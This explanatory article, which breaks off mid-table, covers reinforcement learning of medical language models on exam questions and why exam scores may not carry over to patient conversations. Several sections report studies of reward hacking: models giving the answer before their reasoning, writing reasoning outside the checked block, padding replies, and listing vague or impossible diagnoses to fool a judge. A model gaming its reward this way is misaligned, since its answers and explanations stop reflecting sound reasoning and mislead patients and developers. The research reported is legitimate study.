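# Medical AI models trained on exam questions, and how they fare with real patients

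## Exam questions, rewards and what a patient conversation requires

A medical language model is an AI system that answers health questions in text. Some developers build models specifically for this purpose, but many people ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. Researchers have tested these systems for years on multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams. Since early 2025, some developers have also trained models on such questions with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each right answer.

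Medical AI models are usually tested on MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Leading models now get about 96% of them right, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team at NAVER, 2026). However, a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), found that people in the UK who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The study tested chatbots from 2024, not the models that score 96%, but even these older chatbots could nearly always name a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the scenario directly. Something was therefore lost when members of the public used the chatbots themselves, and a single exam question helps to show what it could be.

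### What an exam question supplies

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled MedQA from exam material for doctors in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part holds 12,723 questions, which they split at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development (checking design choices) and 1,273 for the final test. They deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving four options. In a sample of 100 US questions, 98 described a patient and then asked for something such as the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the examination needed. The other two asked for an isolated fact.

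*MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, prints one of the questions in full. It uses the original version of the set, which has more than four options per question. A 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day. It is getting worse, although she is drinking more water and taking cranberry extract. She otherwise feels well. Her temperature is 36.5°C, her blood pressure 122/77, her pulse 80, her breathing rate 19 and her oxygen saturation 98%. The physical exam shows a gravid (pregnant) uterus and no "costovertebral angle tenderness", meaning she feels no pain when the doctor taps her back over the kidneys. The options for the best treatment are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, nitrofurantoin and none of these. The answer key gives nitrofurantoin, option E.

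This is a reasonable test of medical knowledge. A candidate has to see that the normal temperature and painless back point to an infection of the bladder, not the kidneys, and has to know which antibiotics suit a bladder infection in mid-pregnancy. But much of a doctor's work is already done when the question starts. Somebody has talked to the woman, measured her vital signs, examined her back and left out whatever else she said. The lack of tenderness over her kidneys matters to the answer, but a patient would be unlikely to think of mentioning it. Researchers call a written case like this, with the relevant facts selected and ordered, a vignette.

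The wording helps too. The case is written in the vocabulary of the textbooks the model learned from, so the model need not work out what a layperson means by "it stings" or "my back feels funny". The question also explicitly asks for the best treatment, which assumes that the woman needs one and that someone is available to prescribe it, whereas she might have wanted to know whether she could wait until Monday.

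The exam question also lists the possible answers. The candidate has to recognise nitrofurantoin among six options, which is easier than coming up with it, and a blind guess is right one time in six (one in four on the shortened version). Some questions depend heavily on their options. When the KMed team removed the options from the MedQA training questions, so that their model would have to produce the answer itself, they had to screen out questions that no longer made sense, such as those asking for an exception or the least likely option, and questions whose answer nobody could determine from the question alone.

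### How an answer key becomes a training signal

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it picks each token partly by chance. Its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, set the probability of every possible next token. It can therefore write eight different responses to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The training program samples several responses, scores each one with a rule, and adjusts the parameters so that responses that scored above expectation become more likely and the others less likely. This training uses no worked solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on only the questions and the letters of the correct options.

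"Above expectation" needs a definition, and developers use more than one. Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, in which a second network learns alongside the model to predict the reward. The KMed team compared each response with the other responses to the same question. Its *advantage*, the number that decides how hard the training pushes, is

advantage = (its reward − the average reward of the others) ÷ (the standard deviation of the others' rewards).

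Suppose the model answers the pregnancy question eight times and three of the responses end in E, the right answer. Each right response gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. Before the division, each right response has an advantage of 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71, and each wrong one has 0 − 3/7, or about −0.43. Training then makes the three right responses more likely, including whatever reasoning came before the letter. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The KMed team therefore left such groups out of the training batch and replaced them by sampling more questions.

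The scoring rule can be very short. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a response scored −1 if it broke the required format (reasoning in one marked block, answer in another), 0 if the format was right but the letter was wrong, and 1 if the letter matched the key. Apart from the format check, this multiple-choice reward only compares one letter with another, so it does not assess whether the reasoning is sound or would make sense to a patient. Training also penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting point, but that penalty has no medical content either.

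Researchers call the general approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, which replaced the usual learned judge with a deterministic check: a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct, and nothing otherwise. In the older approach people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to imitate their preferences. Collecting those comparisons costs money, and people disagree. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), credits RLVR with removing both the subjectivity and the cost of the data collection. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives another reason for avoiding learned judges. Its developers had found them prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward in a way that defeats the purpose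 for which someone set it. (A fixed answer key has turned out not to be immune either.)

Exam questions suit this method because they come with answer keys and are plentiful. MedQA has 10,178 training questions. *MedMCQA* (2022), a set drawn from medical entrance exams, has about 194,000 questions across 21 subjects.

The answer keys may be less objective than the method assumes. Jin and colleagues say that they took their questions from real exams and mock tests. According to Alwakeel, Nagori and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Medicine*, only 300 of the 12,723 questions came from the exam company's own tutorial material. The rest came from commercial websites, with no detailed information on who wrote them or how anyone checked the answers. Alwakeel and colleagues also say that one example printed in the MedQA paper has a medically incorrect answer. A program that compares letters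 without error can still reward a wrong answer if the key is wrong. One example doesn't show how many such mistakes MedQA contains.

Researchers used the method in mathematics and programming before trying it in medicine. *Tulu 3* applied it to maths problems and to instructions, such as constraints on the form of a response, where a program can check whether the model complied. DeepSeek then used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and its January 2025 report was widely influential. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought that almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year might owe something to it. Within weeks of the report, Zhang and colleagues released what they called an initial study in medicine.

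They acknowledged that the new material differed from the old. A lucky guess is more likely on a multiple-choice question, which offers only a few options, than on a maths problem, whose answer may be any number. They also called multiple choice "a synthetic setting within the field of medicine" and said that it does not fully represent practical tasks such as conversation.

### From knowledge to a decision

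The same pregnant woman, at home with a chatbot, might type that it burns when she pees and ask whether cranberry juice is enough. She chooses what to mention, and she leaves out the pregnancy, perhaps because she sees no connection. She has not taken her temperature. Nothing she has typed is false, but a model could give an answer that is sensible for the question she asked and wrong for her.

To do better, the model has to notice what she hasn't mentioned and ask whether she could be pregnant, whether she has a fever or back pain, and whether she is allergic to any medicine. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview their patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. The model then has to use what it has learned to give advice that fits her position. The answer "nitrofurantoin" is little use to her because she cannot prescribe it for herself. She needs to hear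 that a urinary infection in pregnancy calls for prompt treatment, and whom to contact. She then has to pick this advice out from the rest of the reply, understand it, believe it, and make the call.

These steps form a chain, and the person gets the benefit of the model's knowledge only if every link holds.

| Link | What has to happen | In the case of the pregnant woman | Does the exam question test it? |
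|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model can connect the facts with the right diagnosis and treatment | It can tell a bladder infection from a kidney infection and knows the suitable drugs | Yes |
| Elicitation | The model obtains the facts that the person has left out | It asks about pregnancy, fever and back pain | No, the facts are on the page |
| Advice | The model recommends something that this person can do | It tells her to contact a doctor or midwife promptly, and why | In part: it tests the choice of treatment, not the wording or the fit to her situation |
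| Understanding | The person takes the advice as the model meant it | She grasps that cranberry juice will not do | No |
| Decision | The person acts on it | She makes the call | No |

Some exam questions come closer to elicitation than this one, such as those that ask which examination the patient needs next. These questions are about missing information, but the question writer has already noticed the gap, and the options list the ways to fill it.

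A rough calculation shows why further progress on exams may do little for patients. If the knowledge link holds 96% of the time and the links fail independently, perfect knowledge would raise the chance that the whole chain holds by only about 4% of its present value. The 96% figure is generous, since real complaints are messier than vignettes. Any further improvement would have to come from the other links.

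Developers who want a model to converse well have had to build much of this missing material themselves. The KMed team put exam questions and diagnosis in one group, because these have reference answers, and requests from patients and clinicians in another, because these have no single correct response. For the second group they used a *rubric reward*, in which another model judges the free-text reply against a list of criteria. Their training conversations come from a simulator in which a language model plays the user. The simulator sets whether a layperson's opening message reveals little, some or all of the relevant information, and it records what the user is holding back. The model playing the assistant cannot see this record, only the conversation so far. At random points the simulator instructs it to ask for what is missing, which no exam question requires of a candidate. Such a simulator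 can cover how a model asks for information and words its advice, but it cannot show whether a living person would understand the reply or act on it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of exam-trained medical models often conflate three claims. The claim about training is that rewarding a model for choosing the correct letter on a multiple-choice question teaches it shortcuts, which let it reach the answer without the reasoning the examiners intended. To test this, researchers have to train a model this way, compare it with versions trained differently, and read what it writes.

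The claim about measurement is that exam scores poorly predict how a model will do in conversation. To test this, researchers need exam and conversation scores for the same models. Exam scores could be a poor guide even for a model never trained on exam questions, because the exam doesn't test whether the model can draw information out of a patient.

The claim about use is that people do not benefit from a model's medical knowledge. Settling it requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not, and the answer may depend as much on the people, the interface and the kind of medical complaint as on the model.

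The disappointing result with laypeople does not show that training on exams was the cause. The dates give reason to doubt that explanation, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, before *Tulu 3* named RLVR and months before Zhang and colleagues tried it on MedQA. Bean and colleagues also chose their three chatbots to represent systems the public might use, and they did not compare training methods. Their result would stand even if exam rewards taught no shortcuts. Similarly, a training run in which a small model learns to game the answer key is evidence about that reward, but it does not show whether a patient who talked to the model would have come away better or worse informed.

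## Training experiments: what a multiple-choice reward teaches

The evidence on whether exam rewards teach shortcuts begins with a small experiment that Zhang and colleagues released in February 2025. They described the shortcut-taking that later researchers tried to fix, but they also found a result in favour of exam rewards.

### A small model and an answer key

Zhang and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters. The base version can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers trained it for ten passes through the MedQA training questions, rewarding it only when it gave the correct letter in the required format.

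For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions with supervised fine-tuning. This older method makes the correct answer more probable after each question, rather than rewarding responses that the model tries out. They tried three learning rates to make the fine-tuned model a serious competitor.

The two models did about equally well on MedQA's test questions. But on the 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult test on which neither had trained, the reward-trained model was about 8 percentage points more accurate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model had probably relied on "spurious correlations and shortcuts", while the reward-trained model had learned to reason in a way that generalizes. The main result of this experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that exam rewards teach shortcuts, at least compared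 with fine-tuning on the same answers.

The 8-point difference could come from the reward, from writing out reasoning before answering, or from both. The reward-trained model wrote some reasoning first, while the fine-tuned model had learned to answer without any, and writing before answering often helps a language model however it was trained. A model fine-tuned on worked solutions would have been a better comparison.

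The second test is also multiple-choice, so a model that gets better at ruling out implausible options will do better on both exams. This skill doesn't help with a patient, who supplies no options.

### Six stages of training

Zhang and colleagues sorted the model's behaviour during training into six stages and gave an example of each. In the first, the model gave short responses that didn't follow the required format, although they often contained an argument. The researchers note that Qwen base models can already reason to some extent. Part of the early rise in reward therefore came from the model learning where to put the answer. In the second stage the model followed the format but was wordy, and in the third it became more concise.

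The example from the third stage shows how thin this reasoning could be. The question is which drug to add to aspirin for a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure, asthma and acute chest pain. The response recommends clopidogrel and beta-blockers. It then rejects propranolol, a beta-blocker, as "not the best choice for this patient", the same phrase it uses for the other three drugs it rejects. The man's asthma is a good reason to avoid propranolol, but the response never mentions it.

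Zhang and colleagues named the fourth stage the "Direct Answer Hacker". At this stage, the reasoning became drastically shorter and began with the answer. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) gives an example about a man with itchy, watery eyes. The only reasoning in the response is a single sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment.

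The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so nothing it writes after the answer can have helped it choose that answer. The choice may still be right, since a model can often pick the correct option without writing anything first. But a doctor who reads the explanation to check the answer is reading a justification the model wrote after choosing.

When Zhang and colleagues tried to penalize this behaviour, the model switched to other wordings that revealed the answer early. When they tried taking reward away for wrong answers, accuracy fell slightly and the model revealed the answer early more often. They saw similar patterns in a model with seven billion parameters. They suspected that a more capable starting model, or one already fine-tuned, might avoid the problem, but left this for later work.

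In the fifth stage, the model reasoned at length before the block marked for reasoning and wrote little inside it. In one example, about a woman with pain in the upper right abdomen, it went through the options step by step and then wrote only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" in the block. The researchers count this as reward hacking too. It seems a much smaller fault than answering first, because the model still reasoned before answering. It broke a layout instruction that the scoring program did not enforce.

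In the last stage, the reasoning moved back inside the block and stayed short, and some reward hacking remained. The model's final response to the chest-pain question has two sentences of reasoning and gives both the diagnosis and a normal measurement of heart function as grounds for the drug.

In mathematics and programming, researchers had seen reward-trained models stop and recheck a step. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in their model and found none. They suggest that exam questions may require less reasoning. They don't report how many responses took a shortcut at any stage, so the experiment shows that shortcuts occur but not how common they are.

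They also remarked that nobody had seen the answer-first habit in mathematics or coding, and suggested that the printed options were responsible. Later work by a different group points to a broader cause. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhaohan Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in maths and code training. In one version, each maths question carried an index number that was also its answer. In another, the scoring program accepted any answer divisible by five. The models learned to exploit both, and when they relied on a shortcut, they typically committed to an answer early in their reasoning. This suggests that multiple choice is one of several ways to make a shortcut available.

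*When Confidence Rises Too Early* also gives a reason to distrust counts of shortcuts made by reading the responses. When GPT-4o was asked to spot shortcut responses to the maths questions from their text, it scored 0.62 for the index numbers and 0.60 for the faulty scoring program, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A method that measured how early the model's probabilities settled on an answer scored about 0.90 on both. A shortcut is easy to spot when the response opens with "the correct answer is C", but harder when the model settles on C at the start and then writes a plausible argument leading up to it.

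### Equal credit for a guess and a diagnosis

The arithmetic of the reward shows why such habits can survive training. Many later medical models use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft did not use. GRPO compares each response with the average of all the responses to the same question, itself included. (The KMed team's variant, described earlier, leaves the response out of its own average.)

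Suppose a model answers a question eight times and two of the answers are right. With a reward of 1 for a right letter and 0 for a wrong one:

- average reward = 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25
- standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433
- advantage of each right answer = (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- advantage of each wrong answer = (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

For the question about the pregnant woman with a bladder infection, suppose one of the two right responses reasons soundly from the examination findings to nitrofurantoin, while the other misreads the case and reaches nitrofurantoin by luck. Both get +1.73, and training makes all the text in both responses more likely, including the misreading. A third response that reasons well but makes a mistake at the last step and gives the wrong answer gets −0.58.

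With five options, a blind guess is right 20% of the time, so the chance that at least one of eight blind guesses is right is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A model that knows nothing about a question will therefore usually be rewarded for at least one response. If it had to write the answer in its own words, and a blind guess had a one in a thousand chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct guess in eight would be about 0.8%. All eight would nearly always be wrong and the model would learn nothing from the question, which is better than learning from a lucky guess.

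Rewarding only the right letter can still favour good reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right letter 90% of the time and guesswork 20%, then over thousands of questions sound reasoning receives four and a half times as much reward, and training will favour it. But when a model can already pick the right letter without reasoning, the reasoning adds no reward, so training has no mechanism to preserve it. That would explain the fourth stage of the Microsoft experiment.

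*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) argues that any program that scores only the final action can reward a procedure that becomes unreliable when the case changes. This is dangerous in a clinic, where a patient's case may differ slightly from the one in training. For example, a model that has learned to pair pregnancy and burning urination with nitrofurantoin gets the exam question right, but it would also give the drug to a pregnant woman whose infection had spread to her kidneys, for whom it is unsuitable.

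Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, directly tested the effect of answer options. They prepared each of a set of competition maths problems in two forms, one with a free answer and one with four options, and kept the model, the questions and the training procedure the same. Accuracy rose steadily with free answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

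The training used no answer key, however. The model answered each question many times, and the training rewarded responses that agreed with the majority. Wrong free-form answers tend to differ from one another, so few of them matched a wrong majority and earned a reward. Wrong multiple-choice answers clustered on the same letter, so they formed majorities and were rewarded. An answer key would prevent this unless the key itself were wrong, so the collapse doesn't predict what will happen in ordinary exam training. But many different mistaken arguments still end in the same few letters, and training with an answer key rewards the ones that happen to end in the right letter.

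### Right letters from wrong reasoning

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) ran into this problem with a much larger medical model. In *Gazal-R1*, they describe the 32-billion-parameter model, built at TachyHealth, a company in Riyadh. They first fine-tuned it on about 107,000 synthetic examples of structured medical reasoning and about 33,000 question-answer pairs with explanations. They then applied GRPO using only multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues had suggested roughly this remedy, using a bigger model and training it on worked reasoning before the rewards begin.

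Adly and colleagues report that hard medical questions often have guessable answers, and that the model could reach the right letter through a "completely illogical or factually incorrect reasoning chain". They call this false positive verification, but do not measure how often it happens in their own model. The percentages in their discussion, such as up to 51% of responses wrongly validated, come from other researchers' studies of other systems.

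They partly blame GRPO and suggest that proximal policy optimization (PPO) could do better with a reward model that judges each step. The reward model probably matters more than the switch to PPO, because the Microsoft experiment used PPO with a reward for the answer letter and the shortcut still appeared.

Gazal-R1 also shows that adding a reward can create a new loophole. Its developers first penalized overlong responses, and the average length fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465. Some of the shorter responses were badly written and contained apparent fabrications. The developers then switched to a rule that rewarded short right answers more than long ones, but gave wrong answers more credit the longer they were, to encourage the model to keep looking for the answer. The model began padding its responses with repeated phrases, so they added a penalty for repeated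 three-word sequences. At one point in training, the model put nearly every word between double asterisks, though it later recovered.

### Penalties for shortcuts

Bin Tarek and Beheshti, at the University of Delaware, set out to fix the two behaviours that Zhang and colleagues had described. Their composite reward starts from the letter reward and subtracts two penalties:

total = 1.0 × letter reward − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × layout penalty

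For the answer penalty, a separate program turns the model's reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity passes a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. This should catch paraphrases, which the earlier attempt missed. The layout penalty applies when the model writes too many words before the reasoning block.

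Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two models of about three billion parameters on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions each from MedQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro. Their "hacking rate" is the share of responses that either detector flagged.

| Model and test | Measure | Original model | Trained without the penalties | Trained with the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedQA | Accuracy | 10% | 34% | 40% |
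| | Hacking rate | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro health | Accuracy | 12% | 19% | 19% |
| | Hacking rate | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, MedQA | Accuracy | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| | Hacking rate | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro health | Accuracy | 18% | 20% | 15% |
| | Hacking rate | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly changed how the Qwen model wrote. They helped Llama on MedQA, but on MMLU-Pro, the unfamiliar exam, both of its measures got worse. Each test had 200 questions, so a difference of five or six points in accuracy could be chance, including Qwen's gain on MedQA and Llama's loss on MMLU-Pro.

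The hacking rate is hard to interpret. The original Qwen model has the highest rate in the table, but it had received no reward in this experiment and so could not have been hacking one. Its accuracy on four-option questions was 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. The hacking rate evidently includes such failures to follow the format. It also relies on the same detectors as the penalties, so a model that learned to evade the detectors would appear to have stopped hacking.

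A further check, with different thresholds, measured the two faults separately. Without the penalties, the detectors flagged at most 1% of responses for giving the answer away and 13% for writing outside the block. With the penalties, the figures were 0% and 2%. Nearly all the improvement was in layout. The answer-first habit, the more serious fault, was already too rare in these runs for the experiment to show much about whether the penalties reduce it.

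### Diagnosis without options

If the list of options encourages guessing, removing the list is an obvious remedy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (July 2026), Hua, Hu and colleagues did this in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. Their model receives a patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope. It writes a ranked list of up to ten possible diagnoses and requests tests to tell them apart. After receiving the results, it gives a final diagnosis.

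A program cannot score such a list by comparing letters, since one disease may have several names. Hua and colleagues therefore had a larger language model decide whether any item on the list matched the true diagnosis. The reward then depended on the item's position. For a correct diagnosis at position *i* in a list of *n*, it was

reward = e^(−i/τ) ÷ (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)),

where τ is a number that the researchers set. At the value of 0.8 that they used for the first list, a correct diagnosis at the top of a list of five earns about 0.71, and in second place about 0.20. A correct diagnosis on its own earns 1. The formula thus favours short lists with the likeliest disease first.

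The model learned two ways to exploit the scoring. It added rare diseases to every case, because a few training cases did have rare answers and the additions sometimes raised its score. Some of its suggestions were impossible, such as a disease that a patient of that sex cannot have. It also gave vague diagnoses that fitted many diseases, which the judging model accepted as matches.

Hua and colleagues tried to counter the first behaviour by having the judge check for contradictions with the case and with basic medical knowledge. For the second, they used the lists of related but wrong diagnoses that came with some of the original case reports. If a proposed diagnosis also matched most of those wrong ones, the judge treated it as too vague. Either fault carried a penalty of 0.3. The experiments that removed one part of the system at a time covered the reward formula and the simulated test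 results but not these penalties, so how much the penalties helped was not measured.

When the researchers gave a reward of 1 for a list containing the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise, the model listed 9.6 diseases on average, close to the maximum of ten. With the position-based reward and a higher τ for the final diagnosis, the average fell to 7.4, and the accuracy of the final diagnosis rose from 31% to 38%.

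Free-text answers make lucky guesses rare, but a person or program has to judge whether each answer means the right thing, and training will teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. Rubric rewards have the same weakness because they also depend on a judge.

### Gains on other exams

There is, however, a good deal of evidence that exam rewards improve exam performance, including on exams the model has not trained on. The cleanest comes from *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model called AlphaMed using GRPO, with eight responses per question and no worked solutions. The reward was 1 for a right answer in the required form and 0 for anything else.

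In a pilot, they trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,200 questions each. One copy saw only MedQA questions, one only MedMCQA, and one only PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts with answers such as yes or no. They then tested each copy on six question sets, and all three improved substantially on every set. The gains they highlight include 15.5 points on MedQA and 8.8 on MedXpertQA, a newer set designed to be much harder. The copy trained on research abstracts also got better at licensing questions, so quirks of a single exam cannot explain the pattern.

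It is less clear what the models had learned. Twelve hundred questions contain little medicine compared with the text a language model has already trained on. Most likely, training got the model to work through the case before answering, which brought out knowledge it already had. Some of the gain may also come from learning to put the answer where the scoring program checks for it, as in the first stage of the Microsoft experiment.

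Accuracy also depended on the source of the training questions. Averaged over the six tests, the copy trained on MedQA reached 59.0%, the MedMCQA copy 57.4% and the PubMedQA copy 55.7%. Doubling the number of questions raised the first two averages by about a point but did not raise the third. When Liu and colleagues trained on difficult questions alone, accuracy rose on MedXpertQA but fell on the other tests. They took this as a sign that the existing tests may be inadequate for judging medical reasoning.

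AlphaMed also began to answer in numbered steps, although the reward did not require them. This differs from the abrupt answers that Zhang and colleagues saw. It fits their guess that a more capable starting model would behave better, since Liu and colleagues began with a larger model that could already follow instructions, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation. Numbered steps are easier to inspect than a bare answer, but they can still be wrong, and Liu and colleagues used accuracy as their measure on all six tests, so their scores do not show whether the steps were correct.

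Liu and colleagues compared AlphaMed with HuatuoGPT-o1. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) had introduced that model shortly before the Microsoft experiment. Its developers had trained it using reasoning copied from an OpenAI model and a learned reward model, which is more elaborate than checking answers against a key. All three pilot copies of AlphaMed scored higher than HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA.

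Fan and colleagues also retested HuatuoGPT-o1, alongside the general Llama model of the same size. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 6 points higher on both four-option MedQA (71.4% against 65.4%) and MedMCQA, but lower on DDXPlus, a diagnosis set that does not come from exams (66.0% against 69.5%). In the pathology study by Hua and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter version included the right disease in its first list in 38% of cases, against 49% for a general model more than four times its size. The difference in size makes the pathology comparison weak evidence. The DDXPlus result is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single model and a single test.

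Gazal-R1's MedQA score rose from 86.9% to 87.1% during the reward stage, a difference of about three questions. Its score rose by 2.3 points on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and by 2.0 on PubMedQA, but fell by 0.4 on MedMCQA. The finished model scored 2.7 points higher on MedQA than its starting model, and most of that gain came from the earlier fine-tuning on worked examples. The model was already strong and already reasoned before answering, which seems to have left the exam reward little to add on MedQA, the exam it most resembles.

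Some developers now train models on exam questions alongside other tasks. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba model that it says serves millions of users. Its developers trained it on 27,000 exam questions with an exact-match reward, together with 42,000 tasks in diagnosis, prescribing and the choice of tests. After this stage, QuarkMed beat DeepSeek-R1 by 52% to 39% on the most senior level of a Chinese professional exam, but scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the two levels below. The report does not compare QuarkMed with its own earlier version on this exam, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the reward. In a later stage, the developers added a separate reward for agreement between the model's reasoning and its final summary, because the two did not always match.

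The practice has continued into 2026. *InfiMed2* (2026) reports a model that learns from both images and text. Its reward training includes 1,800 MedQA questions and gives the right answer nine times as much weight as the format. *CasePlay* (2026) also uses multiple choice, but one model writes the questions from published case reports and another tries to answer them without seeing the report. The first model gets a higher reward for questions that require several clues and several steps of reasoning, and that have plausible wrong options. This could make guessing less successful, although the model that answers the questions also judges their quality.

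Fan and colleagues rewarded the model's reasoning instead of its answer. A separate medical model scored each step, and the lowest score became the reward. This raised the same Llama model's average accuracy on four medical question sets from 63.5% to 74.0%, compared with 67.1% for the majority-vote method. The Llama model trained on the test questions, without the answers, so these figures are not comparable with those of models that had not seen the questions. Fan and colleagues report that it also improved on question sets it had not trained on.

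When Fan and colleagues rewarded the average score of a model's reasoning steps, the reward climbed to its ceiling while accuracy fell. Rewarding the lowest score avoided this. A model can raise the average without fixing a faulty step. For example, if three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.67. Adding three obvious statements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.81, but the lowest score is still 0.2.

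Higher accuracy is still only indirect evidence about reasoning. A direct test would ask physicians to grade the same model's reasoning before and after exam training, without knowing which was which. Bin Tarek and Beheshti came closest. They showed 15 people pairs of responses, and most preferred those from the Llama model trained with the penalties. But the other responses came from the original model, not the one trained on letters alone, so this is weak evidence that the penalties helped. They also had two language models grade the reasoning, but the two sets of grades for the model trained with the penalties barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.055.

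## Training experiments: does exam skill carry over to conversation?

A model that has learned to work through an exam case before choosing an option might also reply better to a worried patient. Researchers call this *transfer*. Testing for it requires training a model on exam questions and then grading its conversation. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test. Other developers instead trained models for conversation and then checked how their exam scores had changed.

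### How HealthBench grades a reply

These experiments all use HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, in which the user is either a layperson or a health professional. The model under test reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Physicians have written a list of criteria for each conversation, called a rubric, and given every criterion a positive or negative weight. Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met. The score of the reply is

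score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met, negative ones included) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

Take the pregnant woman's message about burning and cranberry juice, which leaves out the pregnancy. An invented rubric for her message might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she could be pregnant | +8 | Not met | Not met |
| Asks about fever or back pain | +5 | Met | Not met |
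| Advises her to contact a doctor or midwife | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| States that cranberry juice will cure the infection | −7 | Not met | Met |

The positive weights add up to 20. Reply A scores (5 + 5 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.60, and Reply B scores (2 − 7) ÷ 20 = −0.25. HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations, counts a negative average as zero, and multiplies by 100.

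HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, chosen because leading models did poorly on them. HealthBench Professional is a separate set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. In about a third of these, the physicians were trying to make the assistant fail.

HealthBench comes much closer to a consultation than an exam question does, because its rubric can reward a model for asking about something the user left out. But it grades only one reply, so the model's question goes unanswered and the score does not show whether the model would have used the answer well.

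### From a rubric to a reward

Using rubrics as a training reward requires many more conversations than physicians have graded, so developers usually have language models write both the conversations and the rubrics. Training then works as it does with exam questions, except that the judge's score replaces the answer key. With the rubric above, training would favour Reply A over Reply B, although neither asks about pregnancy.

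The model learns nothing from a prompt when all its replies earn the same reward. These ties are less common with rubrics than with exam questions because rubric scores take many values. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which all eight replies tied for 2.8% of the prompts in the first pass through the data and 7.7% in the third. Ties became more frequent because more groups of replies earned full marks.

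A rubric reward also has to distinguish omissions from errors. Suppose a rubric has three criteria. One reply meets two and makes a false statement about the third, while another meets one and is silent on the rest. If each criterion earns 1 when met and 0 otherwise, the first reply averages 2/3 and the second 1/3, so training favours the reply with the error. Zhu and colleagues gave −1 for a wrong statement and 0 for a missing one, so both replies would average 1/3.

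That removes the advantage of the false statement but creates a tie. When all eight replies to a prompt tied, Zhu and colleagues paired them off and asked a judge which of each pair was better. They used the preference only if the judge chose the same reply after they swapped the order. HealthBench's negative weights also penalize errors, but only those the rubric's writer listed.

### Four specialists and one merged model

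The KMed team at NAVER has published one of the most detailed accounts of how training on exams and training on conversation interact. They started with Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google that can already hold a conversation. They trained a separate copy, or specialist, for each of four kinds of task, rather than training one copy on everything at once.

| Specialist | Training material | Reward |
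|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,500 questions from MedMCQA | 1 for the right option, otherwise 0 |
| Open-ended questions | 9,300 MedQA questions without their options | 1 for the right answer in words, otherwise 0 |
| Diagnosis | 13,000 cases from published reports, rewritten to hide the answer | 1 for the right diagnosis, otherwise 0 |
| Conversation | Simulated exchanges with laypeople and clinicians | Rubric score from a judge |

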